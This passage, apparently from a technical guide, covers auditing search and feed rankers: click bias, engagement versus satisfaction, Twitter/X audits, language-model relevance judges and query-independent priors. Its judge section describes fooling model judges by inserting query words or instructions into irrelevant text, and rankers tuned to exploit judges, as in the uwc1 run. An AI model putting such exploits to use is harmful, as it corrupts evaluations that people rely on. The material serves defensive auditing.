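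Engineers can reduce the distortion by weighting each observation by the inverse of the probability that the policy showed that document at that rank. In the simulations, this weighting removed the distortion caused by the policy but not the error from the model's poor fit, and it did not help when rankings never varied. The simulated users followed the two-tower formula exactly, which real users may not.

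### Impulses and considered preferences

Even when clicks are perfectly corrected for position, they only measure how likely people are to click, and people click things they later regret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2", and treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

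The user views items one at a time. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2, while the user's next-best activity is worth $W$. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$. With probability $p$, however, the item appeals to system 1, and the user moves to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The expected session length $T$ and utility $S$ are

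$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term of each formula covers the items system 2 wanted, and the second covers those the user viewed after system 2 wanted to stop. If $E[S]$ would be negative, the user does not visit and both values are zero.

An invented example with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$ shows how two very different changes can produce the same engagement:

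| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

A platform can't tell the last two rows apart by session length. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions lengthen to 10 items, where utility is zero, and any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a system, every step except the last would win if session length were the only measure.

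In the model, engagement and utility can rise together up to a point if more moreish items are also more valuable to system 2. The model contains no data on how often that happens. It does explain why a platform that wants happy users may still go wrong, and why such a platform needs evidence besides behaviour within sessions.

### Two audits of Twitter and X

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated both sets in random order.

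The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Participants still liked them slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD. But they rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed, which the overall average alone would not show.

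Each participant rated both selections, so differences between users cannot explain the gap. The audit is therefore good evidence about what the ranking selected. But it provides little evidence about lasting effects, because Milli and colleagues did not randomly assign people to use one feed or the other over time.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead compared feeds with users' stated values. They collected the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

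For each user, they calculated a rank correlation between the user's own values and those in the feed, which is 1 if both rank the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The average was 0.302 for all posts from followed accounts, but −0.150 for the values that the ranking amplified. The misalignment was much stronger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so only the result for Democrats is consistent.

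The study also compared users' values with the values in posts they engaged with:

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Favouriting | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Replies would supply about two-thirds of the weighted total at that weight if all other engagement counted as favourites. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, the ranker learns to predict more such replies, and users see more of those posts.

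That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The study is observational, and the paper calls for a causal test. The data on personal engagement cover 961 events from 149 people, including only about 65 replies if the 6.8% share applies. Stated values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants to read, since a person who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying. Milli and colleagues' question about individual tweets measures this more directly. X could test the loop by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and asking that question again.

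### Evidence in favour of engagement ranking

A chronological feed also ranks by a proxy, recency alone, and it may be worse than ranking by engagement. In September 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, objects that Australian legislators want this drop because they regard time on the platform as the harm.

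Mosseri also claims that satisfaction falls, which Constantin's objection does not address. According to Infobae's *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios “acabarán saturados de contenido”* (2026), Instagram asks people every day whether they are satisfied and whether particular posts were worth their time, and Mosseri said both measures drop sharply. He says this happens because brands have the resources to post more often than ordinary users, so they fill a chronological feed. Constantin replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

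Mosseri gave no satisfaction figures, and the reports do not describe how Instagram made the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Instagram has a commercial interest in keeping the ranked feed. Still, the direction of the effect matches the small overall preference that Milli and colleagues found. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Инстаграм*, a Bulgarian report on the same briefing, Mosseri also conceded that ranking over-optimises what the company can measure.

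In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on wellbeing, but wellbeing is a blunt measure of whether a feed shows people what they want.

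Recommendations that follow people's behaviour can also give them enjoyment. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants, and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to look beyond clicks. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention.

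### Swaps, surveys and holdback groups

Without collecting new data, an auditor can subtract the new model's predicted click rate from the actual one and average the differences by old rank and document type. If the errors are related to where the old ranker placed documents, the new model is probably missing something that the old ranker used.

Engineers can measure the effect of position directly by randomly swapping results for a small share of traffic. If they swap neighbours at every rank, they can compare all the positions through a chain of adjacent pairs without moving any result far. They need about 6,700 displays at each position to distinguish a 5% click rate from a 4% one with 80% power at the 5% significance level, but they can pool many documents to reach that number. Engineers can't tell from swaps why people click, since a misleading title attracts clicks at any rank. They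 also need a separate test to measure the effect of where the answer appears inside a document.

Auditors can catch the misleading title by asking users afterwards whether the result was useful. The sample should include results that an alternative ranker would have shown, because auditors can't learn what users missed from ratings of the current results alone. It should also be large enough to break down by topic, because the political tweets differed from the rest. But few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from other users. Users may also prefer things that are bad for them or for others. When Milli and colleagues reranked the collected tweets by stated preference, hostility fell mainly because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If engineers train the ranker to predict survey answers, those answers become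 another proxy, so an auditor needs separate questions that are never used in training.

Detecting slow effects, such as users who engage more for months and then quit, requires a long-running holdback group, a random set of users who stay on an older or simpler ranker while everyone else moves to the new one. The comparison should count everyone originally assigned, including those who leave, because a survey of the remaining users would exclude the most dissatisfied. A small holdback group cannot show what would happen if the platform dropped the new ranker altogether, because its members still see material from creators who have adapted to the ranking that most users get. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses how creators adapt in this way.

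A holdback group can also miss effects that began before it did. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching the ranked feed on made users' opinions on policy and current events more conservative, but switching it off did not make them less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them on the chronological feed. A team that creates its holdback group by switching off the ranker for existing users could therefore find no difference and wrongly conclude that the ranker had no effect. Assigning new users to the group before they see the ranked feed avoids this problem.

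## Checking a language model used as relevance judge

Besides collecting clicks and surveys from users, many teams pay assessors to label documents as relevant or not. Language models now do much of this labelling. A model used as a judge receives a query, a passage and a grading scale, and returns a grade. Teams use the grades to evaluate rankers and to train them. In both cases, engineers keep the ranker that scores best under the judge, so a ranker can score well by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. For example, if the judge overrates passages that repeat the query, a ranker that promotes such passages will score higher.

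### The case for automatic judging

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. Their tool, UMBRELA, reproduces Bing's method with GPT-4o. It grades a passage 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but contains no answer, 2 if the answer is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if the passage is dedicated to the query and answers it. Evaluations often count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

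UMBRELA was tested at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's rankings for all the queries. NIST's assessors labelled 27 queries entirely by hand, while UMBRELA labelled all 301. UMBRELA was more lenient, counting about 110 passages per query as relevant, compared with the assessors' 84. The two sets of labels still put the systems in much the same order. Leniency does not change the order if it raises every system's score equally.

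Kendall's τ, the usual measure of how well two rankings agree, is the share of pairs of systems they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here τ was 0.89, so the rankings from human and automatic labels differed on about one pair in eighteen. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) compared 42 sets of machine labels and also found that many of them ranked systems in a consistent order, though their absolute scores differed.

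Labelling relevance with a language model saves a lot of money. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 labelled 6,554 image-text pairs for about $6. At that price, a team can afford to test systems on many more queries, which makes comparisons between them less dependent on chance.

TREC has not settled on one approach. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that NIST had planned to have assessors label the answers of many language models, but instead supplied reference answers to 37 questions and had GPT-5 compare the models' answers with them. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation that kept human assessors for relevance and made automatic labelling a task for participants.

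Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that the high τ in 2024 was partly due to weak systems that any judge could identify. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, which means that the model's labels and the human labels ordered 24% of system pairs differently. This matters because most teams are choosing between good rankers. Still, 27 queries are too few to order close competitors reliably, and without a comparison between two groups of human assessors, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from errors by the model.

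### Putting the query into irrelevant text

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) noticed in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* that judges' false positives tended to repeat words from the query. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. To test whether the words caused the errors, they ran nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI with three prompts. The basic prompt gave the grading scale and asked for a number. The rationale prompt also asked for an explanation, and the utility prompt asked how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report.

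The test used two kinds of text that should get grade 0. The first was nonsense passages, one for each of 53 queries, each made of 100 words drawn at random from a standard collection of English. The second was real passages that both NIST's assessors and the model under test had already labelled non-relevant, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. Either the whole query was then inserted at a random position or each of its words was inserted at a separate random position, and the model graded the passage again.

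With the basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of the nonsense passages containing the whole query as perfectly relevant. The effect was smaller when the query words were scattered, or with either of the other two prompts. Inserting the query or its words into real passages raised GPT-4's grade more often, but mostly only to 1, which doesn't matter to a team that counts only grades 2 and 3 as relevant. Most of the other models were also susceptible to some degree. GPT-4o was the main exception, particularly on nonsense passages.

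Measuring agreement with assessors did not reliably reveal the problem. Models and prompts with higher agreement tended to make smaller errors on the keyword tests (a correlation of −0.68), but the basic prompt did well on agreement and much worse on the tests.

Newer judges also vary in how much inserted text affects their grades. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, put the query at the start of non-relevant passages and tested four small open models. Gemma 3 graded most of these passages as perfectly relevant, while Qwen 3 and Mistral were fairly robust. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested two larger models. Inserting the query in English raised the false-positive rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Inserting instructions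 raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 69%, though it had little effect on most of the large models in Alaofi and colleagues' tests.

Some language models are stricter than human judges. On the images and texts, o3 missed about a third of the pairs that an expert accepted, and 83% of the pairs it accepted were correct. In an experiment in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the model labelled 44% of documents non-relevant, compared with 33% for the assessors, and 94% of its positive labels were correct. An auditor therefore has to measure the errors of the particular model and prompt in use.

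### The uwc1 run and circularity

A ranker can also exploit a judge without altering any text, by choosing passages that the judge overrates. A team from the University of Waterloo submitted a run called uwc1 to TREC 2024 to demonstrate this. It collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. A language model then compared the top-graded passages in pairs, and the team ranked them by those comparisons, using the grades and preliminary rankings to break ties. Clarke and Dietz report that uwc1 came 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. Because uwc1 used the same model as UMBRELA but a different published prompt, keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have prevented the exploit.

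The team's second run, uwc2, used a language-model judge to reorder the organisers' baseline ranking. The reordering raised the baseline from 9th to 4th place under human labels, and from 7th to 3rd under automatic ones. Judges can therefore make useful rerankers, but evaluating such a reranker with a similar judge is a problem.

An evaluation is circular when the judge and the ranker share a model or a prompt, or when the ranker has trained on the judge's labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to defining BM25's top ten results as the relevant ones, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

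To see what would happen if everyone adopted the judge, Clarke and Dietz reordered all the submitted runs by UMBRELA's grades and evaluated them again. Scores under human labels generally improved. But among the top 60 systems, τ between human and automatic labels fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but only between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

This is close to a worst case, because the rankers used the same labels that later scored them. The reordering also made the systems more alike, and so harder to rank. Among the top five, τ was −0.40, but that figure rests on only ten pairs of systems, seven of which were in opposite orders under the two sets of labels. The inflated scores are stronger evidence, since they do not depend on small differences between systems.

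### Judges that favour language-model rankers

The judge and ranker need not be the same model for this to happen. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had several rankers reorder the top 100 BM25 results for each of 43 queries. They also made an "oracle" ranking by sorting the same results by their human labels. The table shows nDCG@10 under two sets of labels:

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
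|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The oracle necessarily scores highest under human labels, because those labels determined its order. The comparison therefore can't show whether the judge or the assessors were right about any particular passage. It does show that the rankers ordered passages more in line with the judge's labels than with the assessors'. This was true even of RankT5, which belongs to a different model family from the Gemini judge.

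The judge labels one passage at a time, without information about which system retrieved it, so the bias must come from which passages each system selects. The bias does not seem to come from scoring machine-written prose higher. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in the oracle ranking, the judge's scores did not change significantly.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight rerankers as judges. In roughly 40–50% of comparisons, they reproduced human labels or system rankings at least as well as UMBRELA. But they tended to score their own rankings highest, followed by those of other models in the same family. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA scored its own rankings highest and the 13-billion version's second, while the larger version did the reverse. Judges from two older families also scored each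 other's rankings well above those of Rank1, a newer reranker that reasons before it answers. Using a judge from a different family than the reranker it scores therefore helps, but two families can still share a preference.

### Why agreement can disappear after tuning

Alaofi and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 with the basic prompt can be converted into counts for 1,000 passages:

| | Assessor: relevant | Assessor: not relevant | Total |
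|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: relevant | 297 | 233 | 530 |
| Judge: not relevant | 38 | 432 | 470 |
| Total | 335 | 665 | 1,000 |

The judge and the assessors agree on 729 passages, or 73%. Some of that would happen by chance. Two labellers who assigned these totals at random would agree on 49%, and Cohen's κ measures how much of the remaining distance the judge covers:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.729 - 0.490}{1 - 0.490} \approx 0.47$$

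Neither number applies to the passages that a tuned ranker will select. Suppose engineers tune a ranker until the judge marks every passage in its top ten as relevant. All ten then come from the first row of the table. If they are typical of that row, assessors would count only 5.6 of them as relevant.

An untuned ranker might put seven relevant passages in its top ten and make mistakes unrelated to the judge's. The judge approves 89% of relevant passages and 35% of the others, so it would count about 7.3, which is almost exactly right. An engineer who checked the judge on such rankers would conclude that it was accurate, and would then use it to replace a ranker that finds seven relevant passages with one that finds 5.6.

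Tuning to this judge would still help a poor ranker, since only about 3.4 in ten passages drawn at random from the pool would be relevant. This may be why reordering by a judge's grades improved most of the TREC runs. But the true figure can fall below 5.6 if the ranker learns to find the kinds of passage that the judge overrates most.

Systems that write answers can fail in the same way. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that checked its sentences with the judge's prompts and discarded any sentence that failed. They found that tuning a system this way could produce near-perfect scores when the prompts or the answer key had leaked or could be guessed.

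### Auditing the judge

An auditor should first record which models produced the training labels, which ones the ranker contains and which one judges the results. If any of these overlap, the auditor has to use human labels to settle the comparison.

Human labels are most informative for passages that the ranker puts near the top and the judge also grades highly, because errors will be concentrated there if the ranker has learned to exploit the judge. A random sample of all passages would mostly contain easier cases. The auditor should sample the ranker's results by the same rule before and after tuning. Suppose assessors agree with 160 of the judge's 200 positive labels before tuning and 120 of 200 after. The judge's precision has fallen by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A smaller sample of passages that the judge rejected will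 show whether it is also too strict.

The assessors should not see the judge's grades, because people who see a model's label tend to go along with it, according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. Having two assessors label some of the same passages shows how much people normally disagree. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to which labels need checking. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 assigned an average probability of 0.989 to its wrong positive labels and 0.987 to its right ones.

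A judge from another model family is a cheaper check between rounds of human labelling. If the tuned ranker beats its predecessor only under the judge used for tuning, the improvement is probably not real. If it does better under both, the two judges may still share a preference, as RankT5 and Gemini did.

The gullibility tests need only a few dozen passages that both the assessors and the judge have graded 0. The auditor inserts the whole query, then its separate words, then a sentence claiming that the passage contains the answer, and counts how many grades rise to 2 or 3. The auditor should use the production prompt, since the prompt made a large difference to GPT-4. A judge that rejects everything would pass these tests, so the auditor should also insert a real answer that avoids the query's words, as Yu and colleagues did. The grade should then rise to 2, the grade for an answer buried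 in other material.

If the judge fails, a different prompt may help, but it can introduce the opposite error. Asking GPT-4 for an explanation raised the precision of its positive labels from 56% to 68%, but lowered the share of relevant passages it recognised from 89% to about 63%. Engineers can also train with one judge and evaluate with another. But if they choose between rankers by the second judge's scores, they are tuning to that judge too and will need new human labels to check it.

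## Measuring what a ranker scores without the query

Clicks, assessors and language-model judges all favour some documents for reasons unrelated to the query, and a ranker can learn the same preferences. An auditor can measure this with a partial-input baseline, a simple model that sees only part of the input, here the document without the query or only the document's metadata, such as its date, source, URL or popularity. Relevance depends on both query and document, so a model that never sees the query should predict the labels little better than chance. If it does much better, the labels favour certain kinds of document.

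For text, the auditor trains a classifier to separate documents labelled relevant to some query from other documents, then tests it on held-out documents. For a metadata field, the auditor doesn't need to train anything. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) ranks results by one feature alone and compares the nDCG with that of a random order. This comparison is needed because a random order can score well. With three candidates, one of them relevant, a random order averages 0.71, so an nDCG of 0.75 from dates alone would be only slightly better than chance.

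### The relevance prior and findability

Valentini and colleagues used this kind of baseline to study retrievers. They define the relevance prior, $P(R \mid d)$, as the probability that a document $d$ is labelled relevant, given its content but no query. A low prior means that similar documents are seldom labelled relevant, perhaps only because assessors seldom see them.

To estimate the prior, they took the embeddings a retriever had already learned and, without changing them, trained a logistic classifier on top:

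$$\hat P(R=1 \mid d) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\phi(d) + b)$$

Here $\phi(d)$ is the document's embedding, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the classifier's parameters. A classifier this simple can succeed only if the embeddings already separate the two groups fairly cleanly.

They also measured each document's findability, which is its average reciprocal rank over the queries it is relevant to, counting anything below rank 100 as zero. If a document is relevant to two queries and ranks first for one and fourth for the other, its findability is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

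### The planted token

Valentini and colleagues first tested whether a retriever would learn a prior that they had planted themselves. They took 1,000 training queries, each with one relevant answer from the Stack Exchange forums, and about 200,000 unjudged answers of similar topic and length. They then put the string "[X]" at the start of some of the documents:

| Relevant documents with [X] | Unjudged documents with [X] | What [X] indicates |
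|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Certainly relevant |
| 90% | 10% | Nine times as common among relevant documents |
| 50% | 50% | Nothing |

They trained two small retrievers on each version. In the test set, half of the relevant documents carried the token, so it no longer gave any information about relevance.

The retrievers trained on the 100% and 90% versions ranked relevant documents without the token lower than those with it, and the gap was larger at 100%. Those trained on the 50% version showed no gap, and neither did BM25, which does not learn from labels. The classifier also recovered the planted pattern from the embeddings. Only the token's distribution differed between versions, so this is good evidence that retrievers can learn a prior from biased labels and that this prior makes relevant documents harder to find.

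### Results on real retrievers

Valentini and colleagues then trained a classifier on the embeddings of BGE, a high-scoring public retriever, using some 2.3 million relevant and 13 million negative documents from its own training data. On unseen documents, the AUC ranged from chance level on two scientific and medical datasets to about 0.93 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. To find out what distinguished the groups, they had a language model describe the differences between 500 pairs of documents. A second model used each description to classify 250 new documents, and was right 64–90% of the time on the four datasets with the highest AUC:

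| Dataset | Approximate AUC | Typical relevant document | Typical unjudged document |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.93 | Thorough summary of a well-known subject | Short entry on an obscure subject |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.90 | Long overview, often of climate science | Short entry on a minor subject |
| MIRACL | 0.84 | Opening paragraph of an article | Paragraph from further down |
| Natural Questions | 0.76 | Self-contained introduction | Fragment that needs context |

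Much of this comes from how the datasets were built. MIRACL's annotators, for example, wrote queries from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so the opening paragraph usually contained the answer. The Climate-FEVER result is less worrying than its AUC suggests. The dataset's relevant documents are about climate, while its unjudged ones come from all of Wikipedia, so a classifier can separate them by topic.

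Findability rose with the prior on most datasets for BGE and two other neural retrievers, while BM25 showed no consistent trend. But documents with a high prior might be easier to find for other reasons, such as containing more names. Valentini and colleagues therefore took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from the top 10% of priors and matched each with a paragraph from the bottom 10% that was similar in length, vocabulary, position in the article and density of names and numbers. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. All three neural retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily. The gap was much smaller for BM25, but its presence suggests that the matching or the generated queries left some difference between the groups.

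Documents with low priors are often useful. Among Stack Exchange answers, theoretical explanations had high priors and step-by-step instructions had low ones. On Wikipedia, the passages with low priors were brief and contained isolated facts. Among web pages, however, the documents with low priors included badly formatted commercial pages, whose low priors are probably justified.

Valentini and colleagues caution that a high AUC does not prove that the retriever learned the prior during fine-tuning, because its base model may already have separated the documents. To check this, they trained another classifier on embeddings from BGE's base model, Mistral-7B. BGE had a higher AUC on eight of ten datasets, and clearly higher on five. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen the prior, but the relevance labels may not be the cause, because BGE was also fine-tuned on tasks other than retrieval.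 The matched comparison does not establish a cause either.

Testing a retriever before and after training on relevance labels alone gives more direct evidence. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) did this with MS MARCO, a large set of labelled web searches, to see whether retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones. Before training, the retrievers differed in which they favoured. Afterwards, they consistently favoured machine-written passages, although one that had started with an extreme bias in that direction became less biased. Training on other datasets did not always have this effect, so the preference depends on the data and the model.

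### Changing only the date

A prior learned from text is hard to isolate because changing a document's style also changes its content. A prior based on metadata is easier to test, since an auditor can change a date or source name without changing the text.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven language models rerank 100 passages per query, then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage and had the models rerank them again. They dated the first-ranked passage 1926, the next 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 years more recent for the most robust model and 4.8 years more recent for the least robust, and one passage moved 95 places.

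These figures probably overstate the effect of the dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered from below made the average newer, even if it moved by chance. The second run also started from the order the first had produced, which could have changed the results even without the dates. A control run with the same date on every passage would have measured this noise.

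Fang and colleagues also showed four of the models pairs of passages that assessors had graded equally relevant. After a model chose a passage, they dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. Llama 3 8B changed its choice in 25% of cases, Llama 3 70B in 21%, Qwen 2.5 7B in 12% and Qwen 2.5 72B in 9%. Any added text might reverse some close decisions, so an auditor who repeats this test should also run it with the dates swapped. If, for example, 25% of choices change when the preferred passage looks old and 5% when it looks new, a reasonable estimate of the date's effect is 20 percentage points.

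Two other studies suggest that language models favour recent pages, but their evidence is less precise. *What Gets Cited* (2026), presented by an engineer at the software company Sprinklr, reports 252,000 trials on six models and lists recency among the four factors that most affected which item a model cited. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that for questions about cars, the median page cited by AI answer engines was 148 to 217 days old, compared with 493 days for Google's results. This comparison is observational, so the age gap may exist only because the engines searched for different things.

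### Changing only the source

In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues tested twelve models as search agents for shopping, accommodation and scholarly papers. They first identified which websites each agent favoured by comparing items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position. They then paired an item from a favoured site with an equally suitable one from a disfavoured site and swapped the displayed sources, leaving titles and descriptions unchanged. They showed each pair in both orders, so every item appeared with each source label in each position, and random errors should cancel out.

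Agents chose an item more often when it was attributed to the favoured source. The increase was 19 to 65 percentage points for shopping, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for accommodation, although three of the accommodation results could be due to chance. These figures compare sites at opposite ends of an agent's preferences, so two randomly chosen sites would probably differ less.

The preference also affected which items users got in ordinary searches. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items where one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose exactly one. If the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

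*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects for news. When models chose one of three articles about the same event, swapping the outlets' names changed their choices. The preferences also depended on context. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics but 19% for computer vision, which is sensible if the journal's name is evidence of expertise. The source preferences models stated when asked directly often differed from their choices, so an auditor should test choices under realistic conditions rather than rely on a questionnaire.

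### The shuffling test

A paired swap shows that a field can change a decision. To find out how much a field contributes across a whole test set, an auditor can shuffle it:

1. Fix the ranker, the candidates for each query and their labels, and record nDCG@10.
2. Shuffle one field, such as the date, among the candidates for each query. Every document keeps its text but may receive another candidate's date.
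3. Rerank the candidates and recompute nDCG@10. Repeat with about 20 different shuffles and average the results.
4. Restore the dates, mask the text of every candidate, and rerank them again.
5. Compare the two losses, and resample the queries to get a margin of error for each.

Machine-learning engineers call the shuffling step permutation importance. *Learning to Accelerate Decomposition for Multi-Directional 3D Printing* (2020) applied it to a model that ranks ways of cutting up an object, with nDCG@5 as the measure. In search, shuffling within each query matters because shuffling across queries could give a query about this week's news candidates dated 1995.

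Suppose a ranker scores three documents by 0.6 × text match + 0.4 × recency, and only document C answers the query:

| Document | Text match | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

C comes first, so nDCG is 1. Of the six ways to assign the three dates, C stays first in three, drops to second in two and to third in one, so the average nDCG is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.631 + 0.5)/6 = 0.79, a loss of 0.21. Masking the text leaves nDCG at 1, because C is also the newest document and the ranker puts it first on the date alone.

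Over a whole test set, nDCG@10 might be 0.62 normally, 0.55 with shuffled dates and 0.40 with masked text. The losses are 0.07 and 0.22, so the date matters about a third as much as the text. These losses are not shares of a total, because a ranker can partly make up for a missing signal with another.

nDCG can also rise. In the earlier example of a composite score, document B outranked A, which answered the question, mainly because B was newer. That order has an nDCG of 0.631. Swapping the two dates puts A first and raises it to 1. An auditor who looked only for losses would miss this, so the test should also record how much the order changes, whatever the labels say. *RankingSHAP* (2024) takes this approach to explaining rankings, masking the same feature in every candidate and measuring how far the order moves.

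| Order after shuffling | nDCG after shuffling | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The ranker makes little use of the field |
| Changes | Falls | The ranker uses the field and the labels reward it |
| Changes | Hardly changes | The ranker uses the field without any measured benefit |
| Changes | Rises | The field is making results worse |

Click labels may only reflect the old ranker's tendency to rank new pages higher, so a fall in nDCG does not show that the field's weight is justified.

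Shuffling also has technical limits. *An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification* (2022) notes that shuffling gives different results between runs, and that shuffling one of several correlated features creates unrealistic combinations. For example, a page might end up dated two years before the event it reports. Fields that carry the same information should be shuffled together. If only the source name is shuffled, a ranker can still read the source from the URL. In Song and colleagues' tests, showing the URL alone restored over 80% of the effect of source information in nine of eleven models. URLs can also contain the name of the benchmark, which causes a separate problem for held-out audits.

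### When a signal deserves its weight

Some query-independent signals are useful. In *Beyond PageRank*, Richardson, Prakash and Brill trained a model to order web pages without any query, and it did significantly better than PageRank. In *Query-independent evidence in home page finding*, Upstill, Craswell and Hawking discuss earlier evidence that URL type helps people find an organisation's home page. URL type would be much less useful for finding a fact deep in the same site.

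*Relevance Weighting for Query Independent Evidence* (Craswell, Robertson and colleagues, 2005) addresses whether a ranker needs a new signal, how to convert the signal into a score, and whether adding it worked. Its method adjusts the score for overlap with the existing ranker. Suppose 30% of relevant documents are less than a week old, compared with 10% of the others. If recency were independent of the text score, a new document should get a bonus of $\ln(0.3/0.1)$, or about 1.1. But if the percentages are 20% and 16% among documents with similar text scores, the bonus should be only about 0.2, because the text score already reflects most of the difference.

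The conversion can also limit how much damage a signal does. *Fatigued PageRank* (2021) reports that the best version in its experiments used a curve that flattens out at a maximum of 1.8 points. In the BM25 formula given earlier, a query word found in one page in a thousand can add nearly 7 points, so even a very high PageRank can't outweigh a rare word that the page lacks.

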